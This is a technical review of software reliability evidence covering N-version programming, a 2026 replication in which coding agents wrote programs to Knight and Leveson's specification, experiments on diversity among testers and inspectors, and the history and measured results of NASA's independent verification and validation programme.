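Knight and Leveson's data also show a benefit from N-version programming. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 37, averaged over every possible choice of three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million. Shared failures therefore removed most of the theoretical gain, but the remaining 19-fold improvement was still large.

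In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) compared three ordinary programs that vote on the output with a single excellent one, since a customer who can afford three programs could instead spend all the money on one. Hatton concluded that the three would be significantly more reliable than even the best single program that the methods of the time could produce, and cheaper in the long run where failures are costly. The paper also predicted that the advantage of voting would grow as programs improved.

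Littlewood and colleagues tested this last claim by removing the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's data, to imitate better development. The improvement from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold with four programs removed, then rose unevenly to 92-fold with 15 removed. NASA's data showed the opposite trend. Voting only halved failures under the simulated conditions in which single programs failed least, on 38 inputs in a million, but cut them 64-fold under conditions in which single programs failed on 6,387 in a million. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that it is very difficult to predict which trend a project will follow, and that Hatton's rule is therefore unsafe. These figures are also averages, and Littlewood and colleagues noted in their 2001 review that some groups of three programs in Knight and Leveson's data were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

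### The same specification, given to coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, have made it inexpensive to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with Knight and Leveson's original specification. They asked 23 models, each running in one of five agent systems, for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Another 12 delivered no usable program, five delivered one that crashed, and four delivered one that gave wrong answers. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 accepted programs on a million random inputs.

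| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more would fail if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students' programs. This does not mean that the agents' mistakes were more diverse, because the count gives the same weight to an input on which 18 programs fail as to one on which two fail, and the agents' failures were heavily concentrated. By Ron and colleagues' figures, 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of those pairs, 87 were from different agent systems and 81 were in different languages.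 The Shape of Code likewise reports no significant difference between languages, and Bishop had found decades earlier that the choice of language had little effect on common faults.

Most of the overlap came from one geometry error. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can hold them, with the longest side as its diameter. The faulty programs therefore sometimes reported that points did not fit when they did.

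Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their evidence supports this for one group of failures. The specification does not say which of two equivalent angles to measure, and the comparison function that led four students into errors in the 1980s gives a different answer for each. The circle error is harder to blame on the specification, which is clear enough about checking whether points fit inside a circle. The agents that got this wrong seem to have made the same sort of mistake as the students who forgot one of the ways points can lie in a line.

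Voting helped the agents' programs much less than it had helped the students'. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Their published totals also indicate why it fell no further. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs contain the same fault and fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three is then outvoted on those inputs whenever it includes at least two of the 18. There are 153 ways to choose two of them, each of which can go with any of the 30 other programs, and 816 ways to choose three. The number of affected groups is

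153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406,

and their contribution to the average is

5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96 failures.

The reported average is 130.99. The remaining 0.03 would be explained if two other programs both failed on another 10 inputs, since that pair could form a group with any of the other 46 programs. On these assumptions, 17,296 − 5,406 − 46 = 11,844 groups should never fail, and 419 + 10 = 429 inputs should make two or more programs fail. Ron and colleagues report both numbers.

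Voting therefore removed almost every failure except those caused by a single shared mistake. Larger groups would reduce those failures only slowly. With groups of five programs, 27 per cent of groups would include at least three of the 18, and the average would still be about 111 failures.

Ron and colleagues present their result as support for Hatton, but they compared three programs with one average program, whereas Hatton asked whether the same effort would do more good if spent on one. Here it probably would have, because a fault that causes 419 failures in a million has an 8 per cent chance of showing up in 200 random tests but a 98 per cent chance in 10,000. Running that many tests would have been easy because a trusted reference program was available to check the answers, but developers without one can't count on doing the same.

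### From authors to testers

All of these experiments measured mistakes made in writing programs. The results carry over to testers only where finding a fault takes the same understanding as avoiding it. For example, a tester who works out by hand whether three points fit inside a circle will accept the faulty program's answers if they share the programmer's mistaken belief that the circle must pass through all three. A tester who knows no geometry will still find the fault by comparing the program's answers with those of a correct reference program on enough random inputs. Noticing a crash takes no geometry either.

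The experiments bear most directly on testers who write a reference program to use as an oracle, because any mistake they share with the developer will hide a fault. The agents' programs give an idea of the risk. Suppose that 18 of the 48 contain the circle fault, as the totals suggest, and that the developer's program is one of the 18. A tester who picks one of the other 47 as a reference has a 36 per cent chance of picking another faulty program and missing the fault. With two reference programs, the chance that both are faulty is 13 per cent.

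The second reference program is useful only if the tester investigates every disagreement. A tester who accepts the majority answer will pass the developer's program whenever at least one of the two references shares its fault, which happens 60 per cent of the time and is worse than using a single reference. Bishop thought a similar difference in procedure might partly explain some uneven results from back-to-back testing. Researchers on the reactor-protection project examined every discrepancy between three programs and found 31 of 33 faults. Researchers in two other experiments counted a fault as found only if a majority vote exposed it, and they found 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other.

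Knight and Leveson suspected that the problem extended beyond reference programs to test data, because the people who construct it are likely to make the same mistakes that programmers are likely to make. They cited a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. That fits their suspicion, but it could also mean that those faults rarely cause failures and are hard for anyone to trigger.

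## Experiments in which separate people tested the same program

Researchers can measure how much a second tester adds by comparing one tester with two who use the same method. They can measure how much a second method adds by comparing two testers who share a method with two who use different ones. Most researchers have asked only which method finds the most faults, so their experiments don't answer either question.

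### Checking and testing railway signalling programs

Psychologists who visited railway signalling contractors noticed that checkers, who read the code, tended to find different faults from testers, who ran it. But the contractors' checkers and testers did not work independently, and their experience varied, so the psychologists made the comparison in a laboratory. They taught 88 computer science students the principles of signalling, then trained half to check code and half to test it. Each student examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults taken from those the psychologists had seen at the contractors. After some exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

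Littlewood and colleagues used the share of people who missed each fault as an estimate of the difficulty function for each method. Some faults divided the groups sharply. One escaped 15 per cent of the checkers and 94 per cent of the testers, while another escaped 81 per cent of the checkers and 28 per cent of the testers. Averaged over all 16 faults, the proportion left unfound would be:

| People | All checkers | All testers | Half checkers, half testers |
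|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 48.3% | – |
| 2 | 24.4% | 30.6% | 18.9% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 17.7% | 4.7% |

Littlewood and colleagues calculated the figures for pairs, because nobody in the experiment worked in a pair. They multiplied the miss rates for each fault and then averaged the products, which assumes that two people's misses are independent for any given fault. The last row shows the same calculation for four people.

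If misses had been independent overall, two checkers would have left 18.1 per cent of the faults, two testers 23.3 per cent, and one of each 20.6 per cent. Pairs using the same method therefore left more faults than independence predicts, and mixed pairs left slightly fewer. Most of the improvement still came from adding a second person. One person left about 45 per cent of the faults, averaged over the two methods. A second person using the same method cut that by 18 percentage points, and switching the second person to the other method cut it by another 9. A checker and a tester together would have left fewer faults than three testers (22 per cent) but more than three checkers (16 per cent).

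The methods showed opposite strengths on only one of the two programs. On that program, the covariance between the methods' miss rates was negative (−0.038), and a mixed pair would miss 17.9 per cent of faults, compared with 21.7 per cent expected under independence. On the other, the covariance was slightly positive (0.004), and a mixed pair would miss 19.9 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent expected. The same people examined both programs, so the difference probably reflects which eight faults each program contained. On both programs, a mixed pair was still better than two checkers or two testers.

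Four of the 16 faults involved labels that encode which way trains may move over a section of track. Engineers translate these labels from track plans, and during the visits the psychologists had seen them make mistakes both in writing labels and in checking other people's. In the experiment, checkers missed 70 per cent of the label faults and 33 per cent of the others, while testers missed 29 per cent of the label faults and 55 per cent of the others. Within each group of faults, the covariance was close to zero, so this distinction accounts for nearly all of the methods' opposite strengths. Perhaps checkers did badly on labels because they had to apply the same awkward translation rule as the engineer who wrote them, whereas testers could see the program behave wrongly without knowing the rule.

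### Code reading, functional testing and structural testing

A longer series of experiments compares three general-purpose techniques. In functional testing, people choose inputs by studying the specification. In structural testing, they choose inputs that run every statement or every branch of the code. In code reading, they work out what each small piece of code does without running it, combine these findings into a description of the whole program, and compare that description with the specification.

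Glenford Myers published an early experiment of this kind in 1978. Basili and Selby reused a text-formatting program from it in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985), which compared code reading, functional testing and structural testing. They gave four programs with 34 faults in total to 42 students and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. Each person used all three techniques, each on a different program. Among the professionals, code readers found 16 percentage points more of a program's faults than people using the other two techniques, and functional testers found 11 points more than structural testers. One group of students did equally well with code reading and functional testing and worse with structural testing. Another group did about equally well with all three.

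The techniques also differed in the kinds of fault they found. Code readers found the most interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. Functional testers found the most control faults, which send the program down the wrong path. Structural testers were poor at noticing missing code, and 44 per cent of them found no faults of this kind. This makes sense, because structural tests are chosen to run the statements already in the program, so they may not reveal that one is missing.

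Basili and Selby also separated the faults that a tester's inputs exposed from those the tester reported. People who ran the programs reported only 70 per cent of the faults that showed up in their own output. The rest were failures of the human oracle, meaning that the tester did not recognise the output as wrong, and more inputs would not necessarily have helped. Functional testers' estimates of how many faults they had found were unrelated to the actual number, whereas code readers' estimates were fairly accurate.

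*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar experiment, run eight times with 455 students at four universities in Spain and Uruguay. Functional and structural testing each found just under 80 per cent of the faults, while code reading found 47 per cent. This seems to reverse the result for NASA's professionals, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. Juristo and colleagues credited testers with a fault if they had written a test that would expose it, but credited code readers only with faults they reported. Basili and Selby's testers reported only 70 per cent of the faults their tests exposed. If the same were true of the students, counting only reported faults would lower the functional testers' score to about 56 per cent.

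Juristo and colleagues found no type of fault that suited functional testing better than structural testing, or the reverse. They sorted the faults into general categories, such as a missing initialisation or a wrong calculation, but faults from the same category behaved differently in different programs. The railway psychologists had more success with a category specific to the task. Assigning different methods to different faults probably requires knowing what makes faults hard to find in the kind of system being tested.

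The best evidence on pairs in this series comes from another replication, in which 47 students applied the three techniques to small C programs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, by Roper, Wood and Miller, describes the experiment. Wood and colleagues (1997) combined the students' results in pairs, and *More Testers*, by Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), reports the figures for functional and structural testing. One tester found 56.5 per cent of the faults on average, two testers using the same technique found 72.1 per cent, and two using different techniques found 74.8 per cent. Adding a second tester therefore raised the share of faults found by almost 16 percentage points, and having the two use different techniques raised it by less than 3 more.

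Adding a second method helped much less here than in the railway experiment, probably because functional and structural testers both run the program and look at its output, while the railway experiment combined running code with reading it. Littlewood and colleagues measure diversity as the average squared difference between two methods' miss rates. This was about three times as large for checking and testing in the railway experiment as for functional and structural testing here.

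Shimeall and Leveson (1991) compared voting among several versions of a program with techniques for removing faults beforehand. Littlewood and colleagues cite the study as confirming that different methods are best at finding different faults. If so, a customer who pays for several versions and a vote can't safely cut back on testing, because the vote may not protect against the faults that testing would have removed.

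### How much a second person adds

Mäntylä and Itkonen collected results on pairs of people from several kinds of fault-finding. These include their own experiment on a text editor, one by Biffl and Halling (2003) in which people read requirements documents, and one by Nielsen (1992) in which people looked for usability problems in a banking system. In the table below, both members of each pair used the same method. The figures for independent testers and the effective numbers are calculated from the published miss rates.

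| Task | One person misses | Two would miss if independent | Two miss | Effective number of testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway programs, code checking | 43% | 18% | 24% | 1.7 |
| Railway programs, functional testing | 48% | 23% | 31% | 1.6 |
| Small C programs, functional testing | 42% | 18% | 28% | 1.5 |
| Small C programs, structural testing | 45% | 20% | 28% | 1.6 |
| Text editor, two hours each | 86% | 74% | 78% | 1.7 |
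| Text editor, no time limit | 79% | 63% | 69% | 1.6 |
| Requirements documents, four hours each | 82% | 67% | 71% | 1.8 |
| Banking system usability, novices | 78% | 61% | 67% | 1.6 |
| Banking system usability, specialists | 60% | 35% | 38% | 1.9 |

Every pair of testers missed more faults than two independent testers would have, as the difficulty models predict when people use the same method. But the shortfall was moderate, since each pair was as effective as 1.5 to 1.9 independent testers.

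The gap between real and independent testers grows quickly with more people. In the text editor experiment, two people with two hours each found about as many faults as 1.7 independent testers would have, but ten found only as many as about four would have, and forty as many as about nine. Forty independent testers of the same ability would have found almost all of the 54 known faults, while the forty real testers missed about 13. They probably missed more than that, because the 54 don't include any fault that was neither planted nor found by anyone.

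In Biffl and Halling's results, as Mäntylä and Itkonen describe them, adding a reader helped small teams more than mixing reading methods did, but mixing methods helped more in teams of at least five. The evidence is weak, because even by a lenient standard the difference was statistically significant only at eight readers. Still, the pattern fits the diminishing returns that the difficulty models predict for a repeated method.

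### Several testers with little time, or one with plenty

Mäntylä and Itkonen mainly wanted to find out how to divide a fixed number of hours among testers. In one year, 79 students each had two hours to test a set of features in the text editor jEdit. The next year, 51 students tested the same features for as long as they liked and took almost ten hours on average. One student without a time limit found 11.3 faults on average, while five students with two hours each found 19.3 between them, or 71 per cent more for the same total effort. Two students with two hours each found 12.1, slightly more than one student found in ten hours.

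The two groups also differed in other ways, which weakens this evidence for using more testers. The first group worked in a supervised classroom, while the second worked at home and reported their own hours. Mäntylä and Itkonen suggest that the time limit may have made people work faster, and that students without one may not have known when to stop. Biffl and Halling's readers had no deadline, and dividing the same total hours among more readers made little difference to the share of faults found. One person reading for four hours found 18 per cent of the faults, compared with 16 per cent for two people reading for two hours each. One person reading for six hours found 21 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent for three people reading for two hours each.

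More testers also produce more invalid and duplicate reports. On average, the tenth tester of the text editor found about one new fault and submitted between 1.4 and 4.4 invalid reports and between 4.6 and 10.1 duplicate reports of faults that someone had already found. Mäntylä and Itkonen scored each group on both the share of faults it found and the share of its reports that were valid. If duplicates took no effort to process, the best group size was between 7 and 22 testers, depending on the features and the time allowed. If a duplicate took as much effort as an invalid report, the best size was between three and seven.

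### Inspections on a live project

The strongest test with professionals on real work gave a less encouraging result. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, studied developers at Lucent Technologies who were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned 88 inspections of new code to either one or two teams, with one, two or four reviewers per team. The reviewers read the code separately and then met to agree on a list of defects.

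Two reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than one, but four found no more than two. Groups of two and four reviewers did about as well when split into two equal teams as when they worked as one team.

Duplication does not explain these results, because the extra reviewers had not found the same defects as the others. In at least half of the inspections by a single team of two or four, no two reviewers had found the same defect before the meeting. Separate teams found almost none of the same defects. Reviewers in teams of four each found about as many defects as reviewers in teams of two. With so little duplication, a team of four should have found about twice as many defects as a team of two.

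Porter and colleagues suggest that the meetings may have been responsible. Larger teams rejected a higher proportion of the issues their members brought, and some of those may have been real defects. If so, individual reviewers found these defects and the group discarded them at the meeting. Pooling separate written reports, as researchers did in the other experiments, avoids this.

Chance is another possible explanation. Only 13 inspections used four reviewers, and the pieces of code differed in ways that nobody could measure. Porter and colleagues did not know how many defects each piece contained, so they could count only the ones the teams found. A team of four working on unusually clean code would look no better than a team of two working on poor code. The experiment is weak evidence that the third and fourth reviewers were useless, but it shows that a customer can't rely on them.

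### Whether low overlap means diversity

Usability researchers describe a similar pattern, the evaluator effect, in which people who assess the same product with the same method report different problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen compared studies of this effect. Mäntylä and Itkonen report that, in this comparison, the average evaluator found between 18 and 73 per cent of the known problems, depending on the study, with a mean of 37 per cent. These differences alone do not show that the evaluators have different strengths or that a few more of them would soon find everything.

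But evaluators will overlap little if each of them simply misses a lot. Suppose two evaluators each find a proportion p of the problems and their misses are independent. The share of their combined finds that both of them made is

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

When p is 37 per cent, even two evaluators with exactly the same strengths have an overlap of only 23 per cent. The baseline for an observed overlap is therefore 23 per cent, not 100 per cent.

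On that comparison, the text editor's testers look quite similar to each other. Two people who each tested for two hours shared about a quarter of the faults they found between them. Each found only 14 per cent of the known faults, so independent testers would have shared just 8 per cent of the faults they found between them. The actual overlap, though small, was more than three times as high, so the testers' misses were positively correlated.

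Porter and colleagues' near-zero overlap is also weak evidence about the reviewers' strengths, because a typical inspection covered about 300 lines and found only three or four defects, about a third of them at the meeting. If a piece of code had five defects, and two reviewers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding each one, they would find about two and a half between them on average, and 62 per cent of the time they would find none in common.

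False alarms can also produce low overlap, since two people are less likely to invent the same problem than to find the same real one. In Porter and colleagues' inspections, only 13 per cent of the issues that reviewers wrote down were defects that would stop the program working properly. Most of the others concerned style or were mistaken. Porter and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring overlap on true defects alone, and Mäntylä and Itkonen checked every report before counting it. In the railway experiment, the researchers had planted the faults, so they knew which reports were real. Usability researchers usually have no list of known problems, so they rely on someone's judgement that a problem is real and that two differently worded reports describe the same one.

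A more interesting objection is that testers may miss faults through random lapses of attention, so that one tester could do as well as two by trying again. This would hardly matter for finding faults, since random lapses are the easiest misses for a second tester to correct, but it would matter for deciding whether to pay for a new person or a new method. The question remains partly open because none of these experimenters had people test a program, wait, and test it again from the beginning. The available evidence favours a new person. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite an earlier experiment in which people who learned that more faults remained, and had more time to look, found very few more.

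The best way to separate the effect of using different methods from testers' ordinary unreliability is to compare a mixed pair of testers with a pair who use the same method. If the mixed pair finds more of the faults, the difference in method has added something that another attempt by a similar person would not. In the railway experiment, same-method pairs left 27.5 per cent of faults unfound and mixed pairs left 18.9 per cent, a reduction of almost a third. In the data from small C programs, the reduction was about a tenth.

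### Students, small programs and planted faults

Most of these testers were students. NASA's professionals did best with code reading, while students at the two Spanish universities that included it did worst with it, so a ranking of methods from one group may not hold for another. Inexperience could also raise or lower the overlap between testers, because novices may share the gaps in the course they have just taken, while professionals may share the habits of an industry. Expertise does not remove the correlation. In a study by Følstad, five usability specialists together missed 32 per cent of the known problems, when independent evaluators of the same ability would have missed about 8 per cent.

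The programs in the replications by Juristo and colleagues were between 146 and 209 lines long, short enough for one person to read in full. In a large system, testers must choose which parts to examine. Their misses could be closer to independent than in these experiments if they choose different parts, but whole areas could go untested if they all choose the parts with the most obvious risks.

The choice of faults probably affects the results most. The railway psychologists planted only faults that either method could reveal, and Juristo and colleagues made sure that all three of their techniques could reveal every fault. This made the comparisons fair, but it excluded faults that only some of the methods could reveal, where a second method would help most, and faults that none of them could. The experiments could therefore have underestimated both the value of combining methods and the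 number of faults that would remain afterwards.

Basili and Selby likewise used only faults in the code, not in the requirements or specification. Their testers and code readers all judged the programs against a specification they could assume was right, so the experiment did not measure how a mistaken specification can lead them all to miss the same faults.

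## NASA's independent verification programme and its measured results

NASA has used independent verification and validation (IV&V) on much larger programs than those in the experiments. In 1988 it began paying an outside organisation to check the Space Shuttle's flight software, and it now requires IV&V for its most important missions. Researchers have tried to measure IV&V's effect on the Shuttle and on several smaller projects, but their results conflict.

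### From the Challenger accident to the 1993 assessment

Investigations after the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986 also looked at how NASA checked its software, although software did not cause the accident. In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council reported that IBM, which wrote the Shuttle's main flight software, also carried out its "independent" verification and validation (IV&V), with some further checks by NASA's Johnson Space Center. The committee recommended moving responsibility for IV&V outside the Shuttle programme. A committee of the House of Representatives also called for IV&V, and in May 1988 NASA expanded an existing contract with Intermetrics to provide it.

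Intermetrics was separate from IBM, but the Shuttle programme's managers directed and paid both companies. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged NASA to put IV&V outside the programme office's control. Instead, the programme office planned to end the work in October 1992 to save $3.2 million a year. By then the IV&V team had shrunk from 40 people to 24, and it covered six software functions, down from 15.

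The Shuttle office acknowledged that IV&V had been valuable and effective, and said it would keep a strong IV&V effort if money were not a constraint. But it believed the software had matured, and that the existing checks by the developers and NASA's own staff were now enough.

A second National Research Council committee disagreed, and published its view in July 1992, ahead of the full assessment in 1993. Its chair, Nancy Leveson, had run the 27-program experiment with Knight. The committee's main evidence was a list of errors that the existing checks had missed. Since 1988, the IV&V contractors had written or prompted 37 formal error reports, 12 of which described Severity 1 errors, those that could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew.

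Four of the twelve concerned interactions between IBM's software and a backup program written by Rockwell. One could have shut down all the main engines, and the other three could have caused the loss of the Shuttle and its crew if the backup had been needed during an aborted launch. The backup gave the Shuttle some of the protection that N-version programming is meant to provide, but having two programs also created new places for faults. The National Research Council observed that each developer had an incentive to consider only its own components, whereas the IV&V team's job included the connections between them.

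IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the committee's conclusion that the development process was inadequate without IV&V. Each argued that the evidence did not support this for its own part of the work. The committee stood by its conclusion, replying that it had meant the process as a whole. Both sides could have been right, since every organisation can do its own part well and still leave faults in areas that none of them is responsible for.

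The committee thought nobody could accurately estimate the risk of a software accident, so it compared the cost of IV&V with the size of the possible loss. The Shuttle that replaced Challenger had cost about $2 billion. Ignoring the value of the crew's lives, IV&V at $3.2 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of losing a Shuttle by one in 625. A reduction of that size seems plausible given twelve Severity 1 errors in four years, but the committee's argument did not depend on any measurement of how likely those errors were to cause an accident.

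The committee also did not test whether a separate organisation was necessary. It argued against letting NASA's own safety staff take over the work because they lacked the people, expertise and tools, and acquiring these would probably not save money. Neither reason concerns independence. The committee judged other proposed uses of the money, including a new compiler, to be less important than IV&V, but it did not compare IV&V with spending the same amount on more testing by the developers.

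In May 1992, during the committee's work, the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour was trying to reach a satellite in need of repair when the program that calculated the engine firings for the rendezvous failed to produce an answer. The program stored the Shuttle's position and velocity more precisely than the limits it compared them with. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before finding a way around the problem. The fault had entered the software in a 1991 release, three years after IV&V began, and guidance in orbit was one of the functions on the IV&V team's list. The National Research Council cited the incident as a warning about the software, but it also appears that both the developers and the IV&V team missed the fault. The IV&V team may not have looked closely at that part of the software, because it concentrated on ascent and descent.

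### How NASA selects and checks projects today

NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of its software engineering handbook, sets out the current rules. IV&V is compulsory for human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, projects that carry significant amounts of radioactive material, and many medium-sized projects with important payloads. The head of a mission directorate, one of the divisions that run NASA's missions, can add others. An earlier version of the rule gave this power to NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance. The power has therefore moved from a safety official to someone responsible for the missions, although it can only be used to add projects.

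The IV&V programme's budget is separate from those of the projects it checks. If that budget runs out, a project that needs IV&V must pay for it or obtain a waiver. NASA's facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, normally does the work, but some developers may choose an outside company instead. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance* explains that this company is under contract to the developer, which makes it harder for NASA to learn what the company finds. NASA can appoint another team to monitor the arrangement, but that team does not normally analyse the software.

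The analysts usually start when NASA first assesses whether a mission is feasible, or at the latest when it reviews the system's requirements. They receive the design, code and test plans as the developer produces them. The development team can be a hundred or more times the size of the IV&V team, so the analysts cannot examine everything. They rank the software's behaviours by how likely a fault is and how much harm it would do. They and the project negotiate a plan that records what the analysts will and will not check, and a NASA safety official must agree to the plan.

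NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the programme's technical framework, describes how analysts answer their three questions about intended, unintended and adverse-condition behaviour. They trace each requirement through the design and code to a test, to see whether the system will do what it should. They look for capabilities that nobody asked for, which might make it do something it should not. For adverse conditions, they examine how the software controls known hazards and whether the tests include invalid, extreme and rare inputs. They also check whether the simulators used in testing are accurate enough.

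When analysts find a problem, they rate its severity and track it until they or the project closes it. A second group of analysts reviews the most severe issues before they go to the project. The analysts also send their results to NASA's engineering and safety staff, so a project manager is not the only person who knows about a problem.

Many of the analysts' inputs still come from the developer, including the early studies of what the mission needs, the descriptions of how people will operate it, and the requirements. The analysts use these documents to form their own understanding of the system, then judge the design and code against it. They may also use the project's records of known issues and risks. Much of their work on testing is reviewing the developer's tests and results. If an early study leaves out a hazard, the developer may never test for it, and the analysts may never notice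 that the test is missing. They might notice when they compare the documents with what the mission's users need, as they are supposed to do, but they start from the same description of the problem as the developer.

The framework can also be a common cause, since teams on different missions follow it and a gap in it could lead all of them to miss the same kind of fault. For example, a project can show that it meets a requirement by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection. In 2021 NASA added an instruction to consider all four methods, after analysts had concentrated on tests and overlooked some requirements that projects checked in other ways.

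### Audits of the programme's coverage

NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), has twice found gaps in the programme's coverage. In 2003 it reported that NASA had not given the Fairmont facility a complete list of the agency's software projects, so the facility could not make sure that every project had been assessed for how much IV&V it needed. NASA's managers accepted the intent of the recommendations and began to correct the problem.

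NASA OIG's 2014 report *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* found that NASA had identified 17 projects for IV&V that year but could pay for only 13. The other four projects, three Earth-observation missions and a communications satellite, had to accept the risk or reduce it in some other way. Over the previous 20 years, NASA had spent more than $82 million running the Fairmont building, which it did not own and had no legal duty to maintain. The auditors estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years by cutting these costs, for example by moving out.

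If the 17 projects had contained equal numbers of faults, even perfect analysts would have missed 24 per cent of the faults, because they worked on only 13 of the projects. The true share was probably different, because the four unfunded projects may have been less risky. But for missions near the funding limit, paying for any IV&V at all would probably do more to reduce the faults that both developers and analysts miss than improving the analysts' methods would.

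### Four satellite projects at Goddard

NASA had tried IV&V before the Shuttle contract. Around 1980 the Software Engineering Laboratory at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used it on two projects and compared them with two similar projects from the recent past. In all four, Computer Sciences Corporation developed software for operating satellites from the ground. A typical project of this kind took about eight staff-years and produced 57,000 lines of code.

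The IV&V team came from a different part of the same contractor, so IEEE would probably class its work as internal checking. Its members reviewed the requirements and design, ran their own system tests, and reported all the problems they found but did not fix them. The team averaged just over one full-time person and added 16 to 18 per cent to the development effort. In *Methodology Evaluation*, Page judged the trial on seven measures, most of which had a target. The table shows five of these measures.

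| Measure | Target | Two earlier projects | Two projects with IV&V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of all recorded errors | 50% lower | – | 84–90% lower |
| Design errors involving several components, as a share of design errors | 50% lower | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
| Errors found after acceptance testing began, as a share of all errors | 50% lower | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
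| Relative cost of correcting those late errors | 20–25% lower | 2.78 and 2.76 | 2.88 and 2.76 |
| Errors per thousand lines once in operation | Below the usual 0.5–0.6 | – | Both above the usual rate |

On the sixth measure, the share of cost that went on system and acceptance testing, the IV&V projects did slightly better than the earlier two but matched the average for this kind of software. On the seventh, total cost, the IV&V projects cost about 85 per cent more per line of code than the earlier two, though the earlier projects seem to have been unusually cheap. Counting the IV&V team's own time, the IV&V projects cost about 50 per cent more than the average of 12 similar projects.

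Only the result for requirements errors was clearly good. The laboratory did not record errors until coding began, so the drop would make sense if the IV&V team had caught many of them during design. The earlier projects also had at least twice as many requirements errors in operation, so IV&V may have reduced shared misses of this kind. However, it did not reduce the total number of errors in operation. From Page's figures, one IV&V project had about 0.9 errors per thousand lines, compared with 0.3 for one earlier project. Page had expected a small team to have trouble finding simple mistakes in design details.

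Two projects on each side are too few to show whether IV&V works. The IV&V projects may have been harder, and Page thought the laboratory had made many mistakes in its first attempt. The programmers already had strained relations with the people who set requirements, ran acceptance tests and allocated computer time, and the IV&V team became another adversary. Page still expected IV&V to pay for itself on larger ground projects and on smaller flight software projects. The laboratory's later paper, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, reached the same overall conclusion, that IV&V had improved neither the process nor the product in these cases.

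### Two development groups at Virginia Tech

NASA's Langley Research Center later paid for a more controlled comparison at Virginia Tech. Two groups wrote software to the same requirements, and only one had an IV&V team. Gröner, Hayhurst and Holloway (1999) identify the method under study as the US Army's Software Engineering Evaluation System. An earlier Virginia Tech report, *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), describes the same two-group design.

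*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), by Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, reports that the group with an IV&V team detected errors earlier than the group without one and took significantly less time, on average, to remove each error. Its finished software also did substantially better in a test of whether it worked correctly. This last result is the most relevant to shared misses, because both the developers and the IV&V team had missed any faults that remained in the finished software.

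But there was only one group with IV&V and one without it. Even if IV&V had no effect, the group that had it would produce the better software about half the time. Statistical tests on individual faults can show that the two groups differed, but not whether IV&V was the reason, because all the faults in a group came from the same people. The IV&V team also gave one group extra staff. A fair test of separation would give the other group the same number of extra hours from its own testers.

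### Error records from the Shuttle

NASA kept IV&V on the Shuttle after the 1992 dispute, and the Fairmont facility took over its management in 1997. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, studied the 777 issue reports that the IV&V contractor opened between 1988 and mid-1999. Of these, 613 concerned minor matters such as documentation or programming style. The other 164 included 80 that led to a change in the software or a plan to make one, 64 that needed no action, and 20 that led the developer to run or explain a test. Zelkowitz and Rus counted 13 of the 80 as possible defects that could have endangered a mission.

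The contractor raised 47 of these 80 issues while the developer was still working on the requirements or code, and 33 after the developer had released the software to NASA. Release came a year or more before flight, so there was still time to act on the later issues. In the ten releases that Zelkowitz and Rus examined most closely, the contractor raised 24 serious issues before release and 27 after it. The developer of the main software found 886 defects before release and 209 after. The contractor's share was therefore larger after release, when it raised 13 serious issues for every 100 defects the developer found, compared with about three before release. The two counts are not quite comparable, because some issues turned out not to be defects and the developer's count may include minor ones.

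About 40 per cent of the 777 reports concerned the backup program, which made up only about 15 per cent of the flight software. The analysts may have looked harder at the backup, or its developer's own checks may have been weaker.

Zelkowitz and Rus also compared the software before and after IV&V began. NASA had found 14 Severity 1 errors in versions released before 1988 and three in later versions. Nine of the earlier errors flew on missions, compared with only one of the later errors, which was in code that never ran.

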